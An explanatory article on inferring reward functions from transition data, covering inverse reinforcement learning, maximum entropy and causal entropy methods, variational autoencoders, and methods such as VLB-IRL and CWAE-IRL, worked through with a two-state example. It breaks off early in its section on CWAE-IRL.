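# Inferring reward functions from transition data with latent-variable models, and their links to inverse reinforcement learning

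## What does it mean to infer a reward from recorded transitions?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a record of an agent's behaviour to infer its reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number and represents what the agent is trying to achieve. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns as much total reward as possible.

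The agent, called the expert, might be a driver, a robot's human operator or an animal. Its recorded behavior, called demonstrations, consists of transitions. Each transition, written (s, a, s'), contains a state, the action the expert took in it and the next state. The reward is not recorded, so it is a latent variable, a quantity that a model assumes but the data do not contain. Variational autoencoders are neural networks for estimating latent variables, so it is natural to try them on rewards. Whether the inferred variable can be called a reward depends largely on which part of the data it has to account for.

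### The Markov decision process

Both directions model an agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s' | s, a), a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

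A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γ^t times its face value. The value of following policy π from state s is therefore

```
V_π(s) = E[ R_0 + γ R_1 + γ² R_2 + ...  |  s_0 = s ]
```

The Q-value Q_π(s, a) is the same sum when the first action is a and π chooses every action after that. Q* is the Q-value when the later choices are optimal, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

```
Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) max_a' Q*(s', a')
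```

In each state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q*. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. A reward function therefore determines the Q-values and, barring ties, the optimal behaviour. However, more than one reward function may lead to the same behaviour.

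A very small example is enough to see most of what follows. There are two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "switch", both of which work with certainty. Each step spent in B pays 1, whichever action the agent takes there. Steps spent in A pay nothing, and γ is 0.5. An agent that remains in B for ever collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2, and the best it can do from A is to switch at once, so:

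```
Q*(B, stay)   = 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2
Q*(A, switch) = 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1
Q*(A, stay)   = 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
Q*(B, switch) = 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5
```

The optimal policy is to switch in A and stay in B. Real demonstrators are less regular than this. Rawat and Rust point out that an optimal policy almost always picks a single action in each state, whereas most policies that researchers estimate from data are mixtures. IRL therefore often assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert, one who chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ), so that better actions are likelier but not certain. With β = 2, such an expert in A switches with probability

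```
e^(2×1) / ( e^(2×1) + e^(2×0.5) ) = 0.731
```

and in B it stays with the same probability, because the gap between the two Q-values is again 0.5. At β = 0 the expert flips a coin. At β = 10 it switches out of A 99.3% of the time.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) describes two accounts of where the randomness comes from. Economists suppose that the expert sees a private random shock to each action's payoff and picks the action with the highest total. In the maximum-entropy tradition of machine learning, the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its policy random. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, both accounts lead to the same exponential formula, though with "soft" Q-values, which include the value of future shocks or bonuses. In general, soft Q-values and Q* give different choice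 probabilities for the same reward. They agree in the two-state example because A and B lead to the same pair of next states and the extra value is equal in both states, so the gap stays at 0.5.

### The inverse problem

An observer of the two-state expert does not see the reward, only a list of transitions such as (A, switch, B), (B, stay, B), (B, stay, B), (B, switch, A). Given these demonstrations, the states, the actions, the discount factor and the transition probabilities (known beforehand or estimated from the same list), the IRL problem is to find a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, or at least likely.

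The first algorithms came from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They began by characterising every reward function that makes a given policy optimal. Suppose the reward depends on the state alone, so that it is a vector R with one entry per state, and relabel the actions so that the expert's choice in each state is a1. Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, restates the theorem: the policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

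```
(P_a1 − P_a) (I − γ P_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0
```

Here P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and the product of the inverse matrix and R is the value of the expert's policy in each state. The inequality therefore means that, in every state, the expert's action leads to next states that are on average at least as valuable as those reached by any other action. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from the Bellman equation in a few lines. The current state's reward doesn't depend on the action, so it drops out of the comparison.

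In the two-state example, a1 is whichever action leads to B. The expert's policy then has value 2R(B) in B and R(A) + R(B) in A, so the condition reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). Even observing a perfect expert forever would establish only this inequality. The true reward (0 in A, 1 in B) satisfies it, but so do rewards of 5 in A and 6 in B, or −3 in A and 100 in B.

A reward of zero in every state is consistent with any behaviour, because all policies then earn the same and are all optimal. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy and treat it as the key issue in all their algorithms. *Inverse Optimization* (2021), a survey, also mentions potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for an arbitrary function Φ of the state. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so infinitely many rewards fit the same behaviour. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any policy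 is optimal under some reward function, and that for a deterministic policy the reward can be chosen so that no other policy is optimal. If any reward function is allowed, then, observing a policy can never refute the assumption that the expert is pursuing a reward, so that assumption has to come from outside the data.

Ng and Russell deal with degeneracy by adding preferences among the rewards that satisfy the inequality. They look for one that makes the expert's action better than the next best action by the widest possible margin, and they cap the size of the rewards so that the margin cannot grow without limit. They also penalise the sum of the absolute rewards, which pushes most entries to zero. The problem is linear in R, so linear programming can solve it.

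With a cap of 1 and a small penalty, this recipe assigns −1 to A and +1 to B in the two-state example, which is the true reward doubled and shifted down by 1. This reward implies the right optimal policy but misdescribes a Boltzmann-rational expert. With β still at 2, the gap between the Q-values doubles, and the predicted rate of switching out of A rises from 0.731 to 0.881. A large enough penalty produces the zero reward again. The margin rule therefore picks one reward from the permitted set, but the demonstrations provide no evidence for it over the others.

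This version needs the expert's complete policy. Ng and Russell also gave a version for large state spaces, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known state features, and one for the more realistic case where only sampled trajectories are available. The trajectory version works in rounds. It estimates the value of the expert's behaviour by averaging over trajectories, chooses feature weights that separate this value as far as possible from the values of a pool of other policies, solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for the resulting reward, adds the new policy to the pool and starts again. Solving a reinforcement learning problem in every round takes a lot of computation outside small examples.

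### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

Behaviour cloning is a much easier way to use demonstrations than inferring a reward. It trains a network to predict the expert's action from the state, as one would train an image classifier, without using rewards. If the aim is to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same environment, cloning may be enough.

A cloned policy can fail when the environment's dynamics change. Suppose someone rewires the two-state example so that "stay" moves the agent and "switch" leaves it where it is. A clone of the optimal expert still outputs "switch" in A and "stay" in B, so it remains in A if it starts there, and if it starts in B it moves to A after one step and gets stuck. An agent that has the reward function solves the Bellman equation again with the new transition probabilities and goes back to spending its time in B. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via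 Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write that a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics it was trained on, while a reward can in principle carry over to unrecorded dynamics. Ng and Russell had already called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

Economists estimate preferences for the same reason. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it, so past data contain almost no direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. Researchers estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars, together with a higher one on fuel, could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. A model that only copied existing behaviour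 could not have shown whether people would be better off. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application of IRL, Google Maps fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

Recovering the reward is not always necessary. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, for an expert who follows the soft exponential rule, using the logarithm of the cloned policy, log π(a | s), as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. This holds as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. The reward itself is needed when either of these changes, or when the preferences are the object of study. The evidence is also weakest in these cases, because demonstrations from a single MDP, as Villin and colleagues stress, determine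 only part of the reward, and this part transfers only to sufficiently similar dynamics.

### Latent variables and the variational autoencoder

Linear programming returns one reward, but we can instead keep all the candidates and assign each a probability. A latent-variable model has a prior p(z), the plausibility of each value of the latent variable z before any data, and a likelihood p(x | z), the probability of the observed data x given z. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, p(z | x) = p(z) p(x | z) / p(x).

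Suppose there are only two candidates in the two-state example, "B gives a reward of 1" and "A gives a reward of 1", each with a prior of 0.5. The observer sees the expert switch out of A once. With β = 2, this has probability 0.731 if B gives the reward and 0.269 if A does, so the posterior probability that B gives the reward is 0.731. After three such switches it is 0.953. Ramachandran and Amir introduced this approach to IRL in 2007. It also partly addresses degeneracy. Under a reward of zero, a Boltzmann-rational expert would switch half the time, so a zero reward becomes less plausible if the expert keeps switching out of A.

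With two candidates, the denominator p(x) is a sum of two terms. If z is a continuous vector and a neural network computes the likelihood, p(x) is an integral, ∫ p(z) p(x | z) dz, that we cannot compute exactly, so we cannot compute the exact posterior either. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE) for this situation. Its encoder network maps a data point x to a distribution q(z | x) that approximates the true posterior, and its decoder network maps a value of z to a distribution p(x | z) over data. The VAE uses the same encoder for every data point, so after training, inference for a new observation takes a single pass through the encoder.

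To train the encoder one needs a measure of how far q is from the posterior. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q || p) = E_q[log q − log p], which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It cannot be computed directly here, because it contains the unknown posterior. A short derivation gets round this:

```
log p(x) = E_q[ log p(x) ]
         = E_q[ log p(x, z) − log p(z | x) ]
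         = E_q[ log p(x, z) − log q(z | x) ]  +  E_q[ log q(z | x) − log p(z | x) ]
         =               ELBO                 +       KL( q(z | x) || p(z | x) )
```

The last term is never negative, so the other one can never exceed log p(x), the log of the evidence. Hence its name, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Since p(x, z) = p(z) p(x | z), it also has a form that contains only computable things:

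```
ELBO = E_q[ log p(x | z) ]  −  KL( q(z | x) || p(z) )
```

The first term of the ELBO measures how well the decoder reconstructs the data from samples of z. The second penalizes the encoder's distribution for diverging from the prior. Raising the ELBO improves the model's fit, the encoder's approximation to the posterior, or both.

For the single switch out of A, the log evidence is log 0.5 = −0.693. If the encoder outputs 50:50 for every input, the KL term is zero and the reconstruction term is the average of log 0.731 and log 0.269, which is −0.813. If it outputs the true posterior instead, 0.731 to 0.269, the reconstruction term rises to −0.582 and the KL term is 0.111. The bound is then −0.582 − 0.111 = −0.693, which equals the log evidence.

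Training adjusts both networks by following the gradient of the ELBO, and here sampling gets in the way. The expectation is over values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution, which itself shifts as the encoder's weights change, and a bare random draw has no derivative with respect to those weights. The obvious workaround gives gradient estimates that Kingma and Welling found far too noisy to use. Their solution, reparameterisation, moves the randomness outside the network. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, a random generator supplies ε from a standard normal distribution, and

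```
z = μ + σ ε
```

With μ = 0.8, σ = 0.5 and a draw of ε = −0.4, z = μ + σε is 0.6. For that fixed draw, z changes by 1 per unit of μ and by −0.4 per unit of σ, so backpropagation can pass gradients of the decoder's error to the encoder. Kingma and Welling found one draw per data point sufficient when they trained on batches of about 100. If the prior is a standard normal, the KL term needs no sampling. For each dimension of z it is (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)/2, or 0.638 for the numbers above.

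A VAE is conditional if the encoder and the decoder both receive some side information c that the model does not have to reconstruct. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, note that the method carries over almost unchanged, with c as one more input:

```
log p(x | c)  ≥  E_q[ log p(x | z, c) ]  −  KL( q(z | x, c) || p(z | c) )
```

The single-switch calculation was an example of this, with the state A as the side information, the action as the data, and the reward as the latent variable.

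### What the latent variable can stand for

The ELBO contains no term for what z means. Training favours any z that helps the decoder reproduce its target at a low KL charge, and whether this z has anything to do with the expert's wishes depends on how the researcher divides up the transition. The probability of one record has three factors:

```
p(s, a, s') = p(s) · π(a | s) · P(s' | s, a)
```

The expert's reward affects the recorded transitions through the policy π. It affects p(s) indirectly, because the expert's earlier choices led to s. The environment determines P(s' | s, a).

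One design makes z the cause of the next state. *CWAE-IRL* (Kusari, 2019) uses an autoencoder conditioned on s and a. The encoder receives the whole transition and outputs a distribution over a number, which Kusari interprets as the reward. The decoder has to reconstruct s' from s, a and a sample of that number. In other designs, z is the action itself. This is useful when the records contain only states, as a video does, and the model has to infer the agent's action between frames. For example, it should infer "switch" when A is followed by B.

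The latent variable can also be the reward function that causes the expert's actions. The encoder then maps demonstrations to a distribution over reward functions, and the decoder computes Q-values from a sampled reward function and converts them into action probabilities. If the sampled function gives B a reward of 1, for example, the decoder assigns probability 0.731 to switching out of A. The ELBO evaluates the decoder by the probability it assigns to the action the expert took.

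Finally, z can be a label identifying which of several rewards a demonstrator pursues. Because the label is discrete, training can't use the formula z = μ + σε directly and needs another method. The label matters whenever demonstrations come from people who want different things. Suppose half the experts in the two-state example get their reward in B and the other half in A, and both groups visit A equally often. Together they switch out of A exactly half the time, as they would if neither state gave a reward.

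## What are the backward and forward steps in inverse reinforcement learning?

"Backward" and "forward" have two unrelated meanings in IRL. One is the direction of inference. Forward inference goes from a reward function to the behaviour or states it produces, and backward inference goes from recorded behaviour to the reward. In the two-state example, calculating the expert's switching rate from the reward was forward inference, and concluding from a switch that B probably gives the reward was backward inference.

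The same words can describe a direction in time. A backward pass is a computation that runs from the end of an episode to its start, and a forward pass runs from its start to its end. Values call for a backward pass, because the worth of an action depends on what happens afterwards. Visits to states call for a forward pass, because where the agent is at one step depends on what it did before. (Neural networks also have forward and backward passes, but those run through the layers of the network.)

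Many IRL algorithms nest these computations:

```
guess a reward function
repeat                                                  BACKWARD INFERENCE
    find the behaviour that this reward produces        FORWARD INFERENCE
        last step to first: values, action probabilities    (backward pass)
        first step to last: expected visits to each state   (forward pass)
    compare with the expert's behaviour, adjust the reward
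```

Each round of backward inference therefore contains a complete forward problem, which takes one pass in each direction to solve. Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories already had such an outer loop. The passes inside the loop are easiest to see in maximum entropy IRL. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called the causal version of this method the most popular formulation of IRL.

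### Maximum entropy IRL

Suppose that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of known features, θ·f(s). The reward of a path is then θ times its feature counts, which are the sums of each feature along the path. Abbeel and Ng pointed out in 2004 that a learner whose average feature counts equal the expert's must earn as much reward as the expert, whatever the true weights are. The two-state example needs only one feature, which is 1 in B and 0 in A. The feature count is the number of steps in B, and θ is the reward for each step there. A learner that spends as much time in B as the expert therefore earns the same total for any θ.

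Many different policies, and mixtures of policies, have the same feature counts. To choose among them, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the distribution over paths with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is most spread out. It expresses no preference between paths beyond what the match requires. If actions have certain outcomes, this distribution is

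```
P(path) = exp( θ · f_path ) / Z(θ)
```

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f_path) over all possible paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path 2.72 times as likely. The weights that match the expert's feature counts are also the ones that make the demonstrations most probable, so the method is a form of maximum likelihood estimation. Gleave and Toyer note that the likelihood view lets a neural network replace the weighted sum. The maximum entropy argument no longer covers that case, but the method still seems to work well in practice.

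Consider two-state episodes that start in A and last two steps, without discounting. At each step the agent collects the reward of its current state and picks an action. There are four paths:

```
actions            states    reward
stay,   stay       A, A      0
stay,   switch     A, A      0
switch, stay       A, B      θ
switch, switch     A, B      θ
```

The last action makes no difference, because the episode is over before it can pay off. Adding up the exponentials gives Z = 2 + 2e^θ, and the two paths that begin with a switch account for 2e^θ of this. The probability of switching at the first step is therefore

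```
π(switch | A) = 2e^θ / (2 + 2e^θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ))
```

At θ = 1 this is 0.731. The earlier discounted example gave the same figure because β was 2 and the Q-values differed by 0.5, so their product was also 1. The path formula has no separate β, so θ combines how much the expert values B with how consistently the expert acts on it. An expert who valued B twice as much but acted on it half as consistently would behave the same way.

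### The backward pass

With two actions and 50 steps there are already about 1.1 quadrillion action sequences, far too many to list. A backward pass gets the same probabilities without listing them. It starts with a value of zero after the final step and applies these equations at each earlier one:

```
Q_t(s, a)  = r(s, a) + Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) V_{t+1}(s')
V_t(s)     = log Σ_a exp Q_t(s, a)
π_t(a | s) = exp( Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s) )
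```

These are the soft Bellman equations. With discounting, γ multiplies the value of the next state. They differ from the ordinary Bellman equations only in the second line, where the log of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum. If two actions have Q-values of 10 and 0, the soft value is 10.00005, almost the maximum. If both are 1, it is 1.693, which includes a bonus of log 2 for having two equally good options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds a temperature to the equations and notes that they become the ordinary ones as the temperature goes to zero. For a discounted problem that never ends, repeating the soft update converges at the same rate as repeating the ordinary one.

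At θ = 1, the two-step example works out as follows:

```
step 2:   Q(B, stay) = Q(B, switch) = 1        V(B) = 1.693
          Q(A, stay) = Q(A, switch) = 0        V(A) = 0.693

step 1:   Q(A, switch) = 0 + 1.693 = 1.693
          Q(A, stay)   = 0 + 0.693 = 0.693     V(A) = 2.006

          π(switch | A) = exp(1.693 − 2.006) = 0.731
```

The value of A at step 1 is about 2.006, which is the logarithm of Z = 2 + 2e ≈ 7.44. The pass sums over all four paths by adding up two actions at a time.

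Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference between soft Q-values and Q* with three equally good routes to a destination. One road out of the starting point is a route by itself, and the other forks later into two routes. The two roads have equal Q*, so a Boltzmann-rational driver who uses Q* takes each road half the time, and the routes have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. In the maximum entropy model, the forking road's soft Q-value is higher by log 2, and each route has a probability of one third. Ziebart and colleagues object to the Q* version because it makes a route's probability depend on where the roads happen to branch.

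They compared the models on taxi routes in Pittsburgh, using GPS records of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 drivers. The states were the road network's more than 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described each path, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns. On 7,403 test trips, the maximum entropy model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for the Q* model, 75.3% for a maximum-margin method and 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The average log probability of the actual routes was −6.85 under the maximum entropy model and −7.91 under the Q* model, so a typical actual route was almost three times as likely under the maximum entropy model. The choice between the two kinds of Q-value therefore made little difference to predicting the route, but more to estimating how likely a driver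 was to take it.

### The forward pass and the gradient

The backward pass produces a policy. To compare this policy with the demonstrations, the algorithm needs to know how often it visits each state. The forward pass starts from the known distribution of starting states, D_1, and moves the probability along one step at a time:

```
D_{t+1}(s') = Σ_s Σ_a D_t(s) π_t(a | s) P(s' | s, a)
```

Adding up D_t over all steps gives the expected number of visits to each state, and multiplying by the features gives the expected feature counts. The gradient of the log-likelihood, averaged over demonstrations, is then a simple difference:

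```
gradient = expert's feature counts − expected feature counts
```

If the expert spends more time in B than the current reward predicts, the reward for B goes up. If the actual and predicted times match, the gradient is zero and learning stops.

Suppose that the expert switches out of A in 9 of 10 two-step episodes, an average of 0.9 steps in B. At θ = 1, the forward pass puts 0.731 of the probability in B at step 2, so the gradient is 0.9 − 0.731 = 0.169 and θ should rise. Starting at θ = 0 with a step size of 5, the first four rounds are:

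```
θ        predicted steps in B    gradient    new θ
0        0.500                   0.400       2.000
2.000    0.881                   0.019       2.096
2.096    0.891                   0.009       2.143
2.143    0.895                   0.005       2.168
```

The process converges when 1/(1 + exp(−θ)) = 0.9, at θ = ln 9, or about 2.20. Each row of the table requires a new backward pass and a new forward pass. With so few episodes, just one fewer switch (8 in 10) would have lowered the estimate to ln 4, or about 1.39.

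If the expert switches every time, the gradient is 1 − 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), which is positive for every θ, so the estimate grows without limit. An expert's mistakes show how strong the preference is, and this expert makes none. A penalty on large weights keeps the estimate finite, as does a prior. Ziebart and colleagues justify the penalty by the sampling error in the expert's average counts. With a standard normal prior on θ, the most probable value after ten switches in ten episodes is about 1.63, but this number depends as much on the prior as on the expert.

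### When actions have uncertain outcomes

The soft Bellman equations above average the value V over possible next states, while the 2008 algorithm averages exp(V). The two methods agree if each action has one certain outcome, as in the taxi model and the two-state example. If outcomes are random, the 2008 version is only an approximation, which Ziebart and colleagues justify by assuming that the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

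Suppose one action leads to a state worth 4 or a state worth −4 with equal probability, and another always leads to a state worth 1. Neither action has an immediate reward. Averaging V gives the first action a value of 0, and the agent takes it 26.9% of the time. Averaging exp(V) and taking the log gives it a value of log(0.5e^4 + 0.5e^(−4)) = 3.31, because the good outcome dominates the sum, and the agent takes it 90.9% of the time.

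An error of this kind in forward inference also causes an error in backward inference. If a real expert takes the gamble 26.9% of the time, the version that averages exp(V) can fit this cautious behavior only by making the gamble less attractive. With the other values held fixed, it would estimate the good state's value as 0.68 instead of 4.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, trace the problem to what the agent knows when it acts. The agent can't know how a random event will turn out, so future states must not influence earlier actions. They therefore maximise causal entropy, the total uncertainty about each action given only the states and actions up to that point. Entropy over whole paths also includes the randomness of the environment, and, as Gleave and Toyer explain, maximising it favours actions with unpredictable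 results. Maximising causal entropy gives exactly the soft Bellman equations above, and the gradient is still the expert's feature counts minus the expected counts.

Their test used five noisy recordings, each 100 steps long, of a simulated helicopter trying to hover. A maximum-margin method, which looks for a cost function that makes the demonstrations optimal, did poorly because no optimal flight had the same features as the noisy ones. The causal entropy model allows for mistakes in the demonstrations, and the controller that was optimal for its cost function did at least as well as the demonstrator on the true cost, and often better.

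### Control as inference

The exponential formula can also come from ordinary conditional probability. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds an optimality variable O_t to each step. It takes the value 1 if the step is "optimal" and 0 if not, with

```
p(O_t = 1 | s, a) = exp( r(s, a) )
```

A probability can't exceed 1, so no reward may be positive. Subtracting the largest reward from all of them ensures this without changing the policy. Optimality variables turn planning into inference. We assume that O_t is 1 at every step, although nobody observes it, and infer which actions are then probable.

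The answer comes from backward messages. The message β_t(s, a) is the probability that every step from t to the end is optimal, given that the agent takes action a in state s at step t. It obeys

```
β_t(s, a) = exp( r(s, a) ) Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) β_{t+1}(s')
β_t(s)    = average of β_t(s, a) over the actions
```

Hidden Markov models use backward messages of the same kind to infer hidden states. In the two-step example with θ = 1, subtracting 1 leaves a reward of 0 in B and −1 in A. A step in B is then optimal with probability 1, and a step in A with probability e^(−1) = 0.368:

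```
β_2(B) = 1                  β_1(A, switch) = 0.368 × 1     = 0.368
β_2(A) = 0.368              β_1(A, stay)   = 0.368 × 0.368 = 0.135

π(switch | A) = 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.135) = 0.731
```

The logarithms of the messages are soft values. When transitions are deterministic, log β_t(s, a) equals r(s, a) plus the log of the next state's message. log β_t(s) is the log of the sum of exp(log β_t(s, a)) over actions, minus a constant that depends on the number of actions. The constant is the same for every action, so it cancels when we compute a policy from the messages. This recursion is the same as the backward pass of maximum entropy IRL.

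When outcomes are uncertain, the messages average exp(V), and the agent is again too fond of risk. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of chance events as well as those of actions. In the gamble above, it raises the chance of the good outcome from 50% to 99.97%. An agent that plans with these probabilities behaves as if it could influence chance events.

Levine corrects this with variational inference, the method behind the VAE. The approximate posterior q over paths must use the true transition probabilities, and only the policy inside it may vary. Its ELBO is, up to a constant,

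```
log p(all O_t = 1)  ≥  E_q[ Σ_t  r(s_t, a_t) − log q(a_t | s_t) ]
```

The right-hand side is the expected reward plus the policy's entropy. Maximising it recovers the soft Bellman equations that average V. In this ELBO, the optimality variables are the data, the path is the latent variable and the reward is known. In IRL, the path is known and the reward must be inferred. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* therefore describes the forward and inverse problems as two queries in the same model.

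### Putting the reward into the model

In *A Novel Variational Lower Bound For Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gui and Doshi (2023) introduce VLB-IRL, a method that treats the reward as a latent variable. The state and action determine a distribution over the reward r_t, and the reward determines the probability that the action is optimal. They train a neural network to output the distribution of r_t, using reparameterisation as in a VAE.

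The model has two ways to estimate whether an action is optimal. One, p(O_t | s_t, a_t), uses the state and action. The other, q(O_t | r_t), uses the reward. Gui and Doshi derive the bound

```
log p(path) ≥ − Σ_t KL( q(O_t | r_t) || p(O_t | s_t, a_t) ) + terms without r_t
```

so that maximising it over the reward means bringing the two estimates together.

This bound resembles the ELBO of a VAE, but it gives less support for the inferred reward. In the derivation, p(O_t | s_t, a_t) sums to 1 over both values of O_t, so log p(path) is the same for every reward function. The gap between log p(path) and the bound is exactly the KL term, so raising the bound only shrinks that term. It doesn't find a reward that makes the expert's path more probable, whereas maximum entropy IRL does. The connection to the expert has to come from how Gui and Doshi estimate p(O_t | s_t, a_t).

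They estimate it with a classifier trained to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from those of a learner still in training. The classifier's output depends on both the expert and the learner. If "switch in A" makes up 40% of the expert's pairs and 20% of the learner's, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of both gives it a probability of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 0.667 of coming from the expert. Once it also makes up 40% of the learner's pairs, the probability is 0.5. Adversarial IRL also learns rewards through such a classifier.

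For q(O_t | r_t), the immediate reward would be a poor guide, since a good action may pay off only later. In state A of the original two-state example, both actions have an immediate reward of 0. Gui and Doshi use the advantage instead, which compares an action with the value of the state it starts from:

```
advantage     = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)
q(O_t = 1)    = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−advantage) )
```

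With γ = 0.5 and optimal values of 1 for A and 2 for B, the advantage in A is 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0 for switching and 0 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5 for staying. The estimates of optimality are then 0.5 for switching and 0.378 for staying. The reward is part of the advantage, so an error in the estimate can still produce a gradient for the reward network. Training repeats four steps: run the learner, then update the classifier, the reward and the learner's policy.

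Gui and Doshi tested VLB-IRL on five standard control tasks and three in which a simulated robot arm assists a person. For each task, the table shows the average true reward for VLB-IRL and for the best of four other methods.

| Task | Best other method | VLB-IRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 255.6 | 268.0 | 266.7 |
| Hopper | 3,523.9 | 3,588.4 | 3,606.2 |
| Walker2d | 4,719.9 | 4,779.8 | 4,835.8 |
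| HalfCheetah | 9,618.8 | 9,677.6 | 9,714.8 |
| Ant | 5,321.0 | 5,422.1 | 5,547.4 |
| Feeding | −30.3 | 88.1 | 117.7 |
| Bed bathing | −2.3 | 10.9 | 67.6 |
| Scratching an itch | −15.3 | 11.9 | 61.6 |

On the control tasks, VLB-IRL came close to the expert but beat the best alternative by only 0.6% to 5%. The methods differed more clearly on the robot tasks, because these give a positive reward only after the robot reaches its goal. VLB-IRL was the only method with a positive average, but it earned less than a fifth of the expert's reward in bed bathing and scratching, and its standard deviations there were larger than its averages. With noisier demonstrations, it outperformed the expert by 12% to 16% on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, and fell slightly short on LunarLander and Walker2d.

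These scores are probably higher than a user could achieve. Gui and Doshi trained each method with five random seeds and, for each seed, saved the model with the highest return. They don't specify whether the true or the learned reward determined that return. They most likely used the true reward, because the paper's results use "return" in that sense and the learned reward keeps changing during training, which makes returns under it hard to compare over time. Someone with a real IRL problem doesn't have the true reward. All the methods went through the same selection, so it affects the comparison between them less than the scores themselves, though it helps most where performance fluctuates.

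High scores are also better evidence about the learner's policy than about its reward. During training, the difference between the values of the expert's and learner's policies shrank, which Gui and Doshi take as a sign that the learned reward was approaching the true one. But many rewards lead to the same policy, so the policies can converge while the rewards remain far apart. They acknowledge that they haven't established how tight their bound is, and that the algorithm may not converge to the optimum.

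### The cost of the inner loop

Each round requires solving a forward problem, which is quick with two states but meant planning over 300,000 road segments for the taxi network. Ziebart and colleagues made this much faster by restricting the model to a fixed set of reasonably good paths.

When states are continuous, as in robot control, the values can't be listed in a table, so a reinforcement learning run usually replaces the two passes. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) used 5,000 environment steps per iteration to train the policy and another 10,000 to collect the learner's states for the reward update, so a hundred iterations would take 1.5 million steps. When the demonstrations were also used to help train the policy, a maximum entropy method reached 70% of expert performance 2.1 to 3.4 times as fast on three simulated robots, and 18 times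 as fast on Hopper. Much of the usual training therefore goes into rediscovering behaviour that the demonstrations already contain.

Inferring a posterior over rewards instead of a single estimate takes even more computation, because each candidate reward needs its own forward solution. According to *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021), this inner loop is why earlier Bayesian methods failed to scale much beyond small problems with a finite table of states. The forward problem also complicates the ELBO in an early latent-variable model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) treats the reward as a latent function of the state's features and gives the demonstrations the maximum entropy likelihood, exp(Q − V) for each action. This likelihood depends on the reward through the soft Bellman equations,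 so the usual approximations for such models fail. Jin and colleagues make the ELBO tractable by concentrating the approximate posterior for the reward on a single value per state, which discards the uncertainty about the reward itself.

VLB-IRL avoids the nested loop by updating the reward and the policy in parallel, without waiting for the policy to become optimal. This takes much less computation, but if the policy's behavior differs from the expert's, the reward may be wrong or the policy may just not be optimal for it yet. Autoencoders are another way to save computation, with an encoder for backward inference and a decoder for forward inference.

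## Can the reward be the hidden code that reconstructs the next state?

Kusari's CWAE-IRL removes the inner loop of IRL, which solves the forward problem. It also doesn't need transition probabilities or run the agent. Its encoder passes its decoder a single number per transition as the hidden code, and this number is meant to be the reward.

### How CWAE-IRL works

The code is a sample from a Gaussian distribution over the reward r, whose mean and variance the encoder outputs. The encoder and the decoder have two hidden layers each. Kusari starts from the ELBO of a conditional VAE, with the pair (s, a) as side information, s' as the data and r as the latent variable:

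```
ELBO = E_q[ log p(s' | s, a, r) ]  −  KL( q(r | s, a, s') || p(r) )
```

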